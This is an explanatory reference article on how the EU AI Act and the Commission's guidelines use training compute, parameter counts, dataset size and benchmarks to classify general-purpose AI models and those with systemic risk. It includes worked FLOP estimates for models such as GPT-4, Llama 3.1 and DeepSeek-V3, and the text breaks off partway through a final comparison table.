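# Parameter count, dataset size and benchmark results as criteria for designating general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

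## What the AI Act asks to be decided about a model

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the models on which developers build these systems. In a chatbot, for example, the model is the trained network that produces the replies, while the system also includes the web page and chat window. Because one model can be used in many products, the legislators gave separate duties to the model's provider, which is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

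Chapter V requires two decisions about a model. The first is whether it is a general-purpose AI model. If it is, the second is whether it is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the Act's term for its most advanced class. A model that can only forecast the weather therefore cannot be placed in that class, however much computation was used to train it.

The two decisions are easy to confuse because both use thresholds measured in computing operations. The lower threshold, 10^23 operations, is a rule of thumb from non-binding guidelines by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The upper threshold, 10^25, is in the Act itself, and a model that crosses it is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider successfully argues otherwise. Providers first assess their own models, but the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, through its AI Office.

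### Parameters, tokens, FLOP and benchmarks

A parameter is a number inside a model that is set by training. A straight line y = ax + b, fitted to a set of points, has two parameters, a and b. Developers count text training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model might split "unreadable" into three tokens, "un", "read" and "able".

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.2. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, which measures a processor's speed. The thresholds in the Act and the guidelines are totals, so they don't depend on how fast the computer is. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If the set is 200 chemistry questions with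 one right answer each, a model that gets 150 right scores 75%.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe an unnamed language model with 1.54 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens. The Commission puts the model's training compute at about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the lower threshold and about a sixtieth of the upper one.

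The Commission approved the text of these guidelines on 18 July 2025 as document C(2025) 5045, and reportedly adopted them formally on 19 November 2025 as C(2025) 7719. Some cross-references in the July text are off by a few numbers (paragraph 15 refers to paragraph 115 for a definition in paragraph 118), so anyone citing a paragraph should use the number in the adopted version. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but providers have sufficient reason to follow the Commission's interpretation because the Commission bases its enforcement on it.

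### Is the model general-purpose?

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model, and *General-purpose AI models*, published by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, divides the definition into four parts. The two main parts are that the model "displays significant generality" and that it is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however it is placed on the market, so that developers can integrate it into a variety of downstream systems or applications. Another part mentions models trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, a model learns to predict missing or upcoming parts of the data, so the developer doesn't have to label it. The word "including" introduces this part, so such training is typical of general-purpose models but not required. The remaining part exempts models used for research, development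 or prototyping before they reach the market.

None of this contains a number. The nearest thing to one is in the recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but, unlike its articles, are not binding. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters that have learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale "should be considered to display significant generality". Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose AI model, because they can produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough for many tasks. Recital 97 lists some of the ways a model can reach the market, including software libraries, programming interfaces and direct downloads.

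The European Commission decided that it could not draw up a precise list of the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to perform. It wanted a condition that small companies could check easily, and chose training compute, which combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure. Its indicative criterion is that the model's training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, roughly what developers typically use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset, and that the model can generate language (as text or speech, with code counting as text), images from text, or video from text. The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it considers that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities.

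In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported a count by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. Epoch AI found that at least 201 models met the compute condition by exceeding 10^23 FLOP, and that another 126 possibly did.

A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it lacks generality, and a model that misses it is still general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Of the nine example models that the Commission places out of scope, six meet the criterion as the Commission applies it and are excluded only because their range of tasks is narrow. One is a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which generates text and has ten times the necessary compute but can only transcribe. The other five read text aloud, compose songs, produce sound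 effects, sharpen images or repair damaged ones. (The image sharpener is an odd case, because the criterion as worded covers images made from text, and a sharpener starts from another image.) The remaining three models miss the criterion: the chess and weather models because of their type of output, and a small text model because it was trained with only 10^22 FLOP.

The Commission gives no worked example of the opposite exception, a model below 10^23 FLOP that is still general-purpose. A provider of such a model can rely only on the definition in Article 3(63). Benchmarks would be the obvious way to test whether a model meets that definition, and the Commission says in a footnote that it may use them in future, but for now they have no formal role in this decision.

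### Does it carry systemic risk?

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, due to the models' reach or to actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as "the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

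That standard depends on how far a model is from the best models at the time of the assessment. The Commission "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities" and expects the level to change as capabilities grow. A benchmark score that placed a model among the leaders two years ago is therefore poor evidence about a model released today.

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51* contains three devices for putting a model into the upper class.

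**Capability shown directly.** Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks and other indicators, show that it has high-impact capabilities. Neither the Act nor the guidelines name a benchmark or a passing score. The Commission is to specify the tools in delegated acts, which are measures that supplement or amend a law without a full new legislative procedure. Read literally, the Act puts a model in this class as soon as it has frontier capabilities, whatever its training compute. But on the Commission's reading, until there is a delegated act, a provider must notify it only after crossing the compute threshold or making a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A provider that reaches the frontier with less compute could therefore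 have a model in the class without having to notify the Commission.

Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, unless its provider shows otherwise, if the cumulative compute used to train it is greater than 10^25 FLOP. For the lower threshold, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters. The cumulative total also includes other compute, such as what a provider uses to generate synthetic training data that it keeps private. In *Recital 111* the legislators call training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and want benchmarks and other indicators to supplement it.

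*Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission, counting from when the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Training on this scale is planned in advance, so the duty can arise before training is complete. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence. The guidelines call for actual or forecast benchmark results to support this argument, and strongly advise providers to add other information relevant to capability, such as the number of parameters and training examples. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because models classified as presenting systemic risk must have safeguards anyway. The extra duties for such models continue to apply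 while the Commission considers the provider's arguments.

**Designation.** Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can place an individual model in the class by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It has to find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and it has to take into account the seven criteria of Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13*. In plain words they are:

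- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the dataset, measured for example in tokens;
- (c) training compute, in FLOP or as inferred from other variables such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each kind, and special types of data such as biological sequences;
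- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it has access to;
- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
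- (g) the number of registered end-users.

This reference concentrates on parameters, data and benchmarks, and uses training compute as the yardstick for them.

Annex XIII assigns no weights to its criteria and, apart from the threshold of 10,000 business users, gives no figures. That threshold supports only a presumption about market impact, not one of systemic risk. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria and gives examples such as data, users, types of input and output, autonomy, scalability and tools. It does not mention the number of parameters, although this is the first criterion in the Annex. Because designation can rest on equivalent impact as well as equivalent capability, a very widely used model with middling benchmark scores is not automatically excluded.

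The measures therefore have different roles in the two decisions:

| Measure | Is the model general-purpose? | Does it carry systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | At least one billion points to generality (recital 98) | Annex XIII(a), no figure; evidence against the presumption |
| Training data | "Large amount" (Article 3(63), recital 98), no figure | Annex XIII(b), no figure; evidence against the presumption |
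| Benchmarks | No formal role yet | Article 51(1)(a) and Annex XIII(e), no figure; evidence against the presumption |
| Training compute | More than 10^23 FLOP, together with type of output (guidelines, not binding) | More than 10^25 FLOP (Article 51(2), a presumption); also Annex XIII(c) |

### What each class entails

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, inform the companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of genuinely free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.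 This exemption does not apply to models in the upper class. Their providers must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

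### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), in force since 27 July. Its best-known effect is to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or change how the Act classifies them. It amends Articles 50 and 56 but none between them, so Articles 51 and 52 are unchanged. In Article 3 it revises the definition of a safety component and adds two definitions of company size, but leaves points 63 and 64 unchanged. Annex XIII is also unchanged.

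One amendment elsewhere makes the general-purpose label more consequential. When the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and an AI system based on it, the AI Office now has exclusive competence to supervise the system as well, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and law enforcement.

Under the amended Article 97, the European Commission can still change the 10^25 threshold and the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act. Parliament or the Council can veto such an act, normally within three months. The Commission has mentioned a new value and additional thresholds as possibilities. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

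## Estimating training compute when the exact count is not public

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run either from the chips used or from the size of the model and its training data. The European Commission accepts both methods. Anyone judging a published figure needs to know which method produced it, because each depends on different inputs and outsiders often have to guess some of them.

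### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Manufacturers publish it, and it depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100 chip reaches close to 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. They fall short of the peak because data takes time to move through memory and some calculations have to wait for others. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) puts utilisation at between 20% and 60% for language models. Outside experts wrote the paper for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, so its recommendations are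 not Commission policy.

OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how the method works for a model whose developer has not published the figure. Leaked data, reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, suggests that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The peak speed of an A100 is about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. With 95 days (8.2 million seconds) and an assumed utilisation of 35%, the calculation is:

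25,000 × (3 × 10^14) × (8.2 × 10^6) × 0.35 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

At 20% utilisation the result would be 1.2 × 10^25, and at 60% it would be 3.7 × 10^25. Guessing the utilisation therefore introduces a threefold uncertainty even if the leak is accurate. The whole range is above the upper threshold of 10^25, but a model half the size of GPT-4 could fall on either side of it.

### Estimating from parameters and data

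The parameter-based method needs only two numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (its active parameters), and D is the number of tokens it processes in training, counting repeats.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, which takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. This takes about four operations per parameter: one multiplication and one addition to trace the error back to earlier layers of the network, and another pair to calculate how the parameter itself should change.

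Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The short formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the tokens in a text to one another. This computation grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues compare the short formula with a detailed calculation that includes it and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The two results differ by only about 6% because Meta trained the model mostly on texts of around 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens. The short formula would be less reliable for a model trained mainly on texts that long.

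According to the European Commission, the short formula is safe to use when the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of input tokens. This test is not much help, because even very small language models have millions of parameters, and one twelfth of a 131,000-token input is about 11,000.

The hardware figures provide a rough check on the result for Llama. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, which would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations at an assumed utilisation of 40%. Training runs for leading models usually take two to four months, so the result is plausible.

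The two methods don't always agree this well. In a comparison of 23 models, they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues therefore recommended that providers report both results and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). The Commission's rule is looser, allowing a provider to choose any method if, in its best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The provider must document its assumptions.

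Near a threshold, the choice of method can change the classification. A model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP by one method would be at about 1.3 × 10^25 by the other if they differed by the average factor. The duty to notify the Commission depends on the provider's own estimate, so a provider that arrives at 9 × 10^24 in good faith doesn't have to notify, but it must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life.

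### What counts towards the total

Both formulas give the compute of a single training phase, so the provider still has to decide which phases and supporting activities to add up. For the upper threshold, recital 111 includes activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first phase on a large, general dataset), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (shorter training afterwards). The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The outside experts would count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

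| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that the provider keeps private | Counts, including discarded samples | Doesn't count if the data could be reused for other models |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if the data could be reused for other models |
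| Training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the model learns from | Doesn't count | Usually doesn't count, but running the teacher during training does |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The main dispute is over synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. Erben and colleagues would treat it like any other dataset, because a developer can store it and use it to train many models. They also argue that an auditor would struggle to tell which model generated a text, and that the compute needed to produce a training example depends on how many attempts were rejected first. They acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission follows the recital for private synthetic data, but excludes public synthetic data because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other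 public material. A provider that generates 100 private samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

The Commission's rule can greatly increase a model's compute total. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N operations. If the generating model is the same size as the model in training, and the provider keeps one token in ten, generation takes 20N operations for each token kept, and training on that token takes another 6N. A model trained entirely on such data, with 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the short formula, would have a cumulative total of 1.3 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule. It would therefore be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, although it would be well below the threshold under the experts' proposal.

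The experts do count generated data when it is closely tied to the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, roughly 500 times less. Leaving out the self-play would therefore omit almost all the computation used to develop the program. The Commission's general rule also counts the self-play.

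The experts and the Commission also differ on models built from the parameters of existing ones. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each and combines them into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. The experts' rule would count only the largest contribution, 2 × 10^24 FLOP, plus any later training. The Commission wants providers to include the compute used to train all the combined parameters, which appears to mean at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The experts concede that their rule could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. It is safer for providers to follow the Commission's version.

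### What the AI Office can find out

A provider can know its training compute quite accurately and fairly early. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers have a rough parameter count and dataset size one to three months before training starts, and a final configuration in the last two weeks before it. The Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the main pre-training run begins.

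A provider that has to notify the AI Office should report its estimated training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how it made the estimate, including any approximations.

Even for models below the upper threshold, the technical documentation for a general-purpose model must cover the compute used, the training time, the model's design and its known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must give the AI Office this information on request, unless the open-source exemption applies. The Commission can also request documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92, but it must keep trade secrets confidential. A developer that keeps its training compute from competitors and the public should therefore still expect to disclose it to the AI Office.

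Checking the figure is harder than obtaining it. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates with each other and with an estimate from energy use, and treating a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. But honest estimates by the first two methods can differ by a factor of two, so a provider that reported half its true compute might go undetected. The provider also supplies most of the inputs and could falsify them consistently. Cloud companies' records would be more independent, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and the experts think it is unclear whether the AI Office has the legal authority to demand such records.

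### What outsiders can estimate

Everyone else depends on published details, leaks and inference. Epoch AI produces the most widely used estimates and documents its methods in *Estimation*. Its researchers use the developer's own figure if there is one. Otherwise they prefer to count operations from the model's architecture and data, because hardware-based estimates usually require a guess about utilisation. If they have too little information for either method, they may infer compute from benchmark scores.

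Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three confidence labels, which correspond to 90% confidence intervals:

- **Confident:** within a factor of 3 of the true value, in either direction
- **Likely:** within a factor of 10
- **Speculative:** within a factor of about 31

These ranges are wide for a legal threshold. With a "Likely" estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26. The label reflects whichever of a model's recorded compute, parameter count and dataset size is most uncertain, so the compute estimate alone may be more certain than the label suggests.

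In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had reached 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that were probably below that level but couldn't be ruled out. It labels only nine of the 33 entries "high-precision" and gives no numerical estimate for eight. Among the models released in 2025, xAI's Grok-3 has a high-precision estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, based on its training time, the available hardware and company statements. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10^25. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, based largely on assumptions about how much bigger it is than earlier Claude models.

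For large models like these, even a poor estimate may be enough to classify them. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, also from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Even if that estimate were 31 times too high, the true figure would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the Act's threshold of 10^25.

Inflection-2.5, a 2024 model from Inflection AI, is a much harder case. The company reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, just below the threshold. But Epoch AI assigned Inflection-2.5 a figure of 1.0 × 10^25, the same as the reported figure for its predecessor, Inflection-2, because the newer model performed better on a range of benchmarks. Better performance is weak grounds for moving a model up to the threshold, because a better model can use less compute.

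Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to estimate from outside. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. Chips spend much of the time generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently than pre-training does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pre-training. To estimate compute from the number of chips and the total training time, an outsider therefore also needs to know how the developer divided that time between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

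For the leading models of 2026, some of the best public evidence is about whole companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent publications, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Erben and colleagues cite a cost of roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP of training. At that price, the quarter's spending would pay for more than 1,000 training runs at the threshold, so a flagship model from such a company very probably exceeds it. The spending figure can't be used to estimate the training compute of Claude Fable 5.2 or any other individual model, because a company also uses compute for experiments and for serving customers.

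### What an exact figure would still miss

Even with an exact training compute total for every model, the AI Office would not know which models were the most capable, because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.

Better training methods and cleaner data let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is likely to be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. Frontier language models have also advanced, and Epoch AI estimates that their training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A fixed compute threshold therefore captures increasingly capable models, but these may be further and further behind the best.

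In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The student benefits from the teacher's training, but the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation as a way for developers to achieve comparable capabilities while staying below a compute threshold.

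Fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data, a related technique, can produce large gains on a narrow task. In an experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, it raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as the original training. Small models still seem to be less flexible than larger ones across different subjects, so a result like this is better evidence of one skill than of general frontier capabilities.

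Reinforcement learning after pre-training counts towards cumulative compute, but the total doesn't show how much was used for it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to post-training, and the model's reasoning improved far more than that share would suggest. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, its later flagship, than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training. Ranking the two models by compute alone would wrongly place GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

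**Compute used to answer.** A model can also produce better answers by using more computation after training, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by generating several answers and choosing the best. Training compute does not include this computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that it could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it. The gains have limits, since a model at the level of GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its usual answering compute. Including this compute in the threshold would be awkward, because the same model could be above or below the line depending on how someone used it.

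Erben and colleagues leave such computation out because they expect downstream companies to add it after the developer has finished its work. That argument is unconvincing for reasoning models such as o3, which OpenAI itself trains and sells to work through problems at length. Outsiders also can't reliably infer such models' training compute from benchmark scores, because part of their performance comes from the extra compute they use when answering. Epoch AI didn't use this method for o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for that reason.

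### Hooker's critique and the experts' reply

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds as governments had designed them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Erben and colleagues replied to five of her objections a year later.

Hooker's central objection is that the link between compute and capability is uncertain and changing. She notes that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, and that more and more large models on a public leaderboard score below the best small ones. But she is comparing parameter counts, and training a small model on enough data can take a lot of compute. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters used more training compute than one with 3.8 billion. Hooker's examples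 are therefore stronger evidence against judging models by parameter count than against judging them by compute.

The experts accept that smaller models will reach capabilities that once required more compute, but they cite evidence that compute and capability are linked overall. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text, which is what pre-training directly improves. Compute also helps to predict average performance over many tasks, though it is unreliable for any single task. The experts rely on the Commission's power to individually designate capable models below the threshold. This is legally reasonable, but the Commission must then be able to recognise such models by other criteria.

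Hooker also objects that no government has justified its choice of number, which could be so low that it captures too many models or so high that it is "decorative". The experts agree that 10^25 lacks a clear scientific justification. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 because they would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Only a handful of models exceeded the EU threshold when Hooker wrote, but Epoch AI estimated that at least 33 did a year later, so the greater problem for the EU has been capturing too many models. Even 10^26 might not stay selective for long, since Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027.

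Her objection about measurement is now somewhat weaker. She complained that the rules left important details of FLOP counting open, which made them easy to exploit, but the Commission's guidelines have since settled many of those details, including synthetic data, distillation and number formats. The experts' own reply is less persuasive for unusual architectures. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for networks that replace most multiplications with simpler operations. They get this number by dividing 6 by the saving in energy, which is not the same as the reduction in the number of operations.

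Hooker's fourth objection is that training compute doesn't reflect data quality or better training techniques. The experts would adjust the threshold for these. But they recognise elsewhere that greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold and the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. A single threshold can't both stay matched to a fixed level of capability and cover only a small group of leading models.

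The two sides mostly agree on the last point, that fixed thresholds become outdated. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year. The experts considered a similar mechanism that would set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. They worried that developers couldn't plan around it and that leading companies might time their disclosures to influence it, so they preferred continuous review by a regulator with technical staff.

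Hooker would also use an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, likewise call compute thresholds one tool among many, but treat capability tests as a supplement. Heim is also one of the experts who replied to Hooker. The main practical argument for keeping compute as the first filter is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, from the planned number of parameters and amount of data, whereas a regulator can't test a model until it exists.

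## Parameter count as a criterion

Recital 98's threshold of one billion parameters is the only figure for model size in the AI Act. Under the recital, models of at least that size that also meet its condition on training data count as both general and competent at a wide range of tasks, so they satisfy the two main parts of the definition in Article 3(63). But the legislators didn't specify how much training data counts as "large", so the provider of a two-billion-parameter model can't classify it from the recital alone.

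### From a billion parameters to 10^23 FLOP

In its April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the AI Office proposed replacing the two conditions, on parameters and on data, with a single compute threshold of 10^22 FLOP. It would presume that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose above this threshold and not general-purpose below it, though evidence could overturn either presumption.

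The AI Office based the figure on four unnamed models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters. It estimated that their training compute ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The models at the two extremes, one for language and one for images, both had a billion parameters, so models of the same size can differ fortyfold in training compute. The AI Office conceded that compute was an imperfect proxy, but thought it the best available for legal certainty. It considered benchmarks too immature to provide reliable criteria.

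The European Commission raised the figure tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP, in its final guidelines of July 2025. It explained in a footnote that the draft had relied on several models below 10^23 FLOP that academic groups or research non-profits had trained purely for research, and that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. This explanation concerns who trains such models, so a company selling a model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP can't take it as evidence that the model lacks generality.

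The Commission also replaced the presumption with an "indicative criterion" and narrowed image generation to text-to-image models. The law firm Freshfields noted that the higher figure means fewer models will presumptively qualify than the draft had led companies to expect. The figure was still 10^23 in July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

The new list of examples has eight models, with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Their estimated training compute runs from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, with a median of about 1.6 × 10^23, so the threshold is near the low end of the range. The highest estimate, for a language model with one billion parameters, looks doubtful. The Commission calculated it from chip-hours, assuming 50% utilisation. By the parameter-based formula, the model would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach 6.5 × 10^23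 FLOP, three times as many as any other model on the list. Either utilisation was well below 50% or the chip-hours included other work. The threshold doesn't depend on this model, but the example shows the risk of relying on a single method.

The same formula shows how demanding the criterion is for a model that only just meets the recital's parameter count:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

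A model with one billion parameters must be trained on about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, compared with about 1.7 trillion to reach the draft figure of 10^22 FLOP.

One of the Commission's own examples falls between the two tests. It is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The model has almost four times the recital's parameter threshold, but its training used only three quarters of the compute in the criterion. It would have met the compute criterion with 4.4 trillion training tokens. The 600-million-parameter model meets that criterion despite having too few parameters for the recital, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

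The smaller model is easier to classify. Recital 98 doesn't say that models below a billion parameters lack generality, so it doesn't contradict the Commission's criterion, and the provider should assume that the model is general-purpose unless its range of tasks is narrow. The criterion suggests that the larger model is not general-purpose, but the Commission allows exceptions. Anyone arguing for one could cite recital 98, since 3.3 trillion tokens is hard to describe as a small amount of data. The larger model's provider should therefore check what the model can do before relying on the compute figure.

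### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. In most of its layers, the designers replace one large block of parameters with many smaller blocks, called experts, and add a small router that selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released in 2026, has 384 experts in each layer. The router picks six, and one further expert processes every token. The total parameter count includes all the experts, because the computer has to store them, but the active count includes only the experts used for a given token.

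Neither recital 98 nor Annex XIII specifies whether to count total or active parameters. The total is the more natural reading of "number of parameters". Large models meet the recital's one-billion threshold on either count, but the choice could matter for a small mixture-of-experts model with, say, 3 billion total parameters and 500 million active ones. A provider that submits a parameter count to the Commission should give both numbers.

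Only the active parameter count is correct for estimating the compute of a mixture-of-experts model, because an expert that the router doesn't select performs no operations. The AI Office stated this explicitly in its draft. In the final guidelines, the Commission's formula uses the "total number of model parameters", but the Commission offers it only for dense models, where the total and active counts are the same. Applying the formula to a mixture-of-experts model overestimates its compute, often by a factor of ten or more.

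DeepSeek-V3 shows how much this matters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the threshold for systemic risk. Using the total parameter count would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is six times the threshold and 18 times the correct figure.

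The hardware figures confirm that the smaller estimate, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is right. DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 by the number of chip-seconds gives 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. That is about a third of the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its peak with 8-bit numbers, and DeepSeek used a mixture of formats. The larger estimate would require 6.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second from each chip, about three times its 8-bit peak.

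DeepSeek also published the figures for two newer models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). All three are below 10^25 FLOP by the correct calculation and above it by the wrong one:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (active) | Wrong result (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
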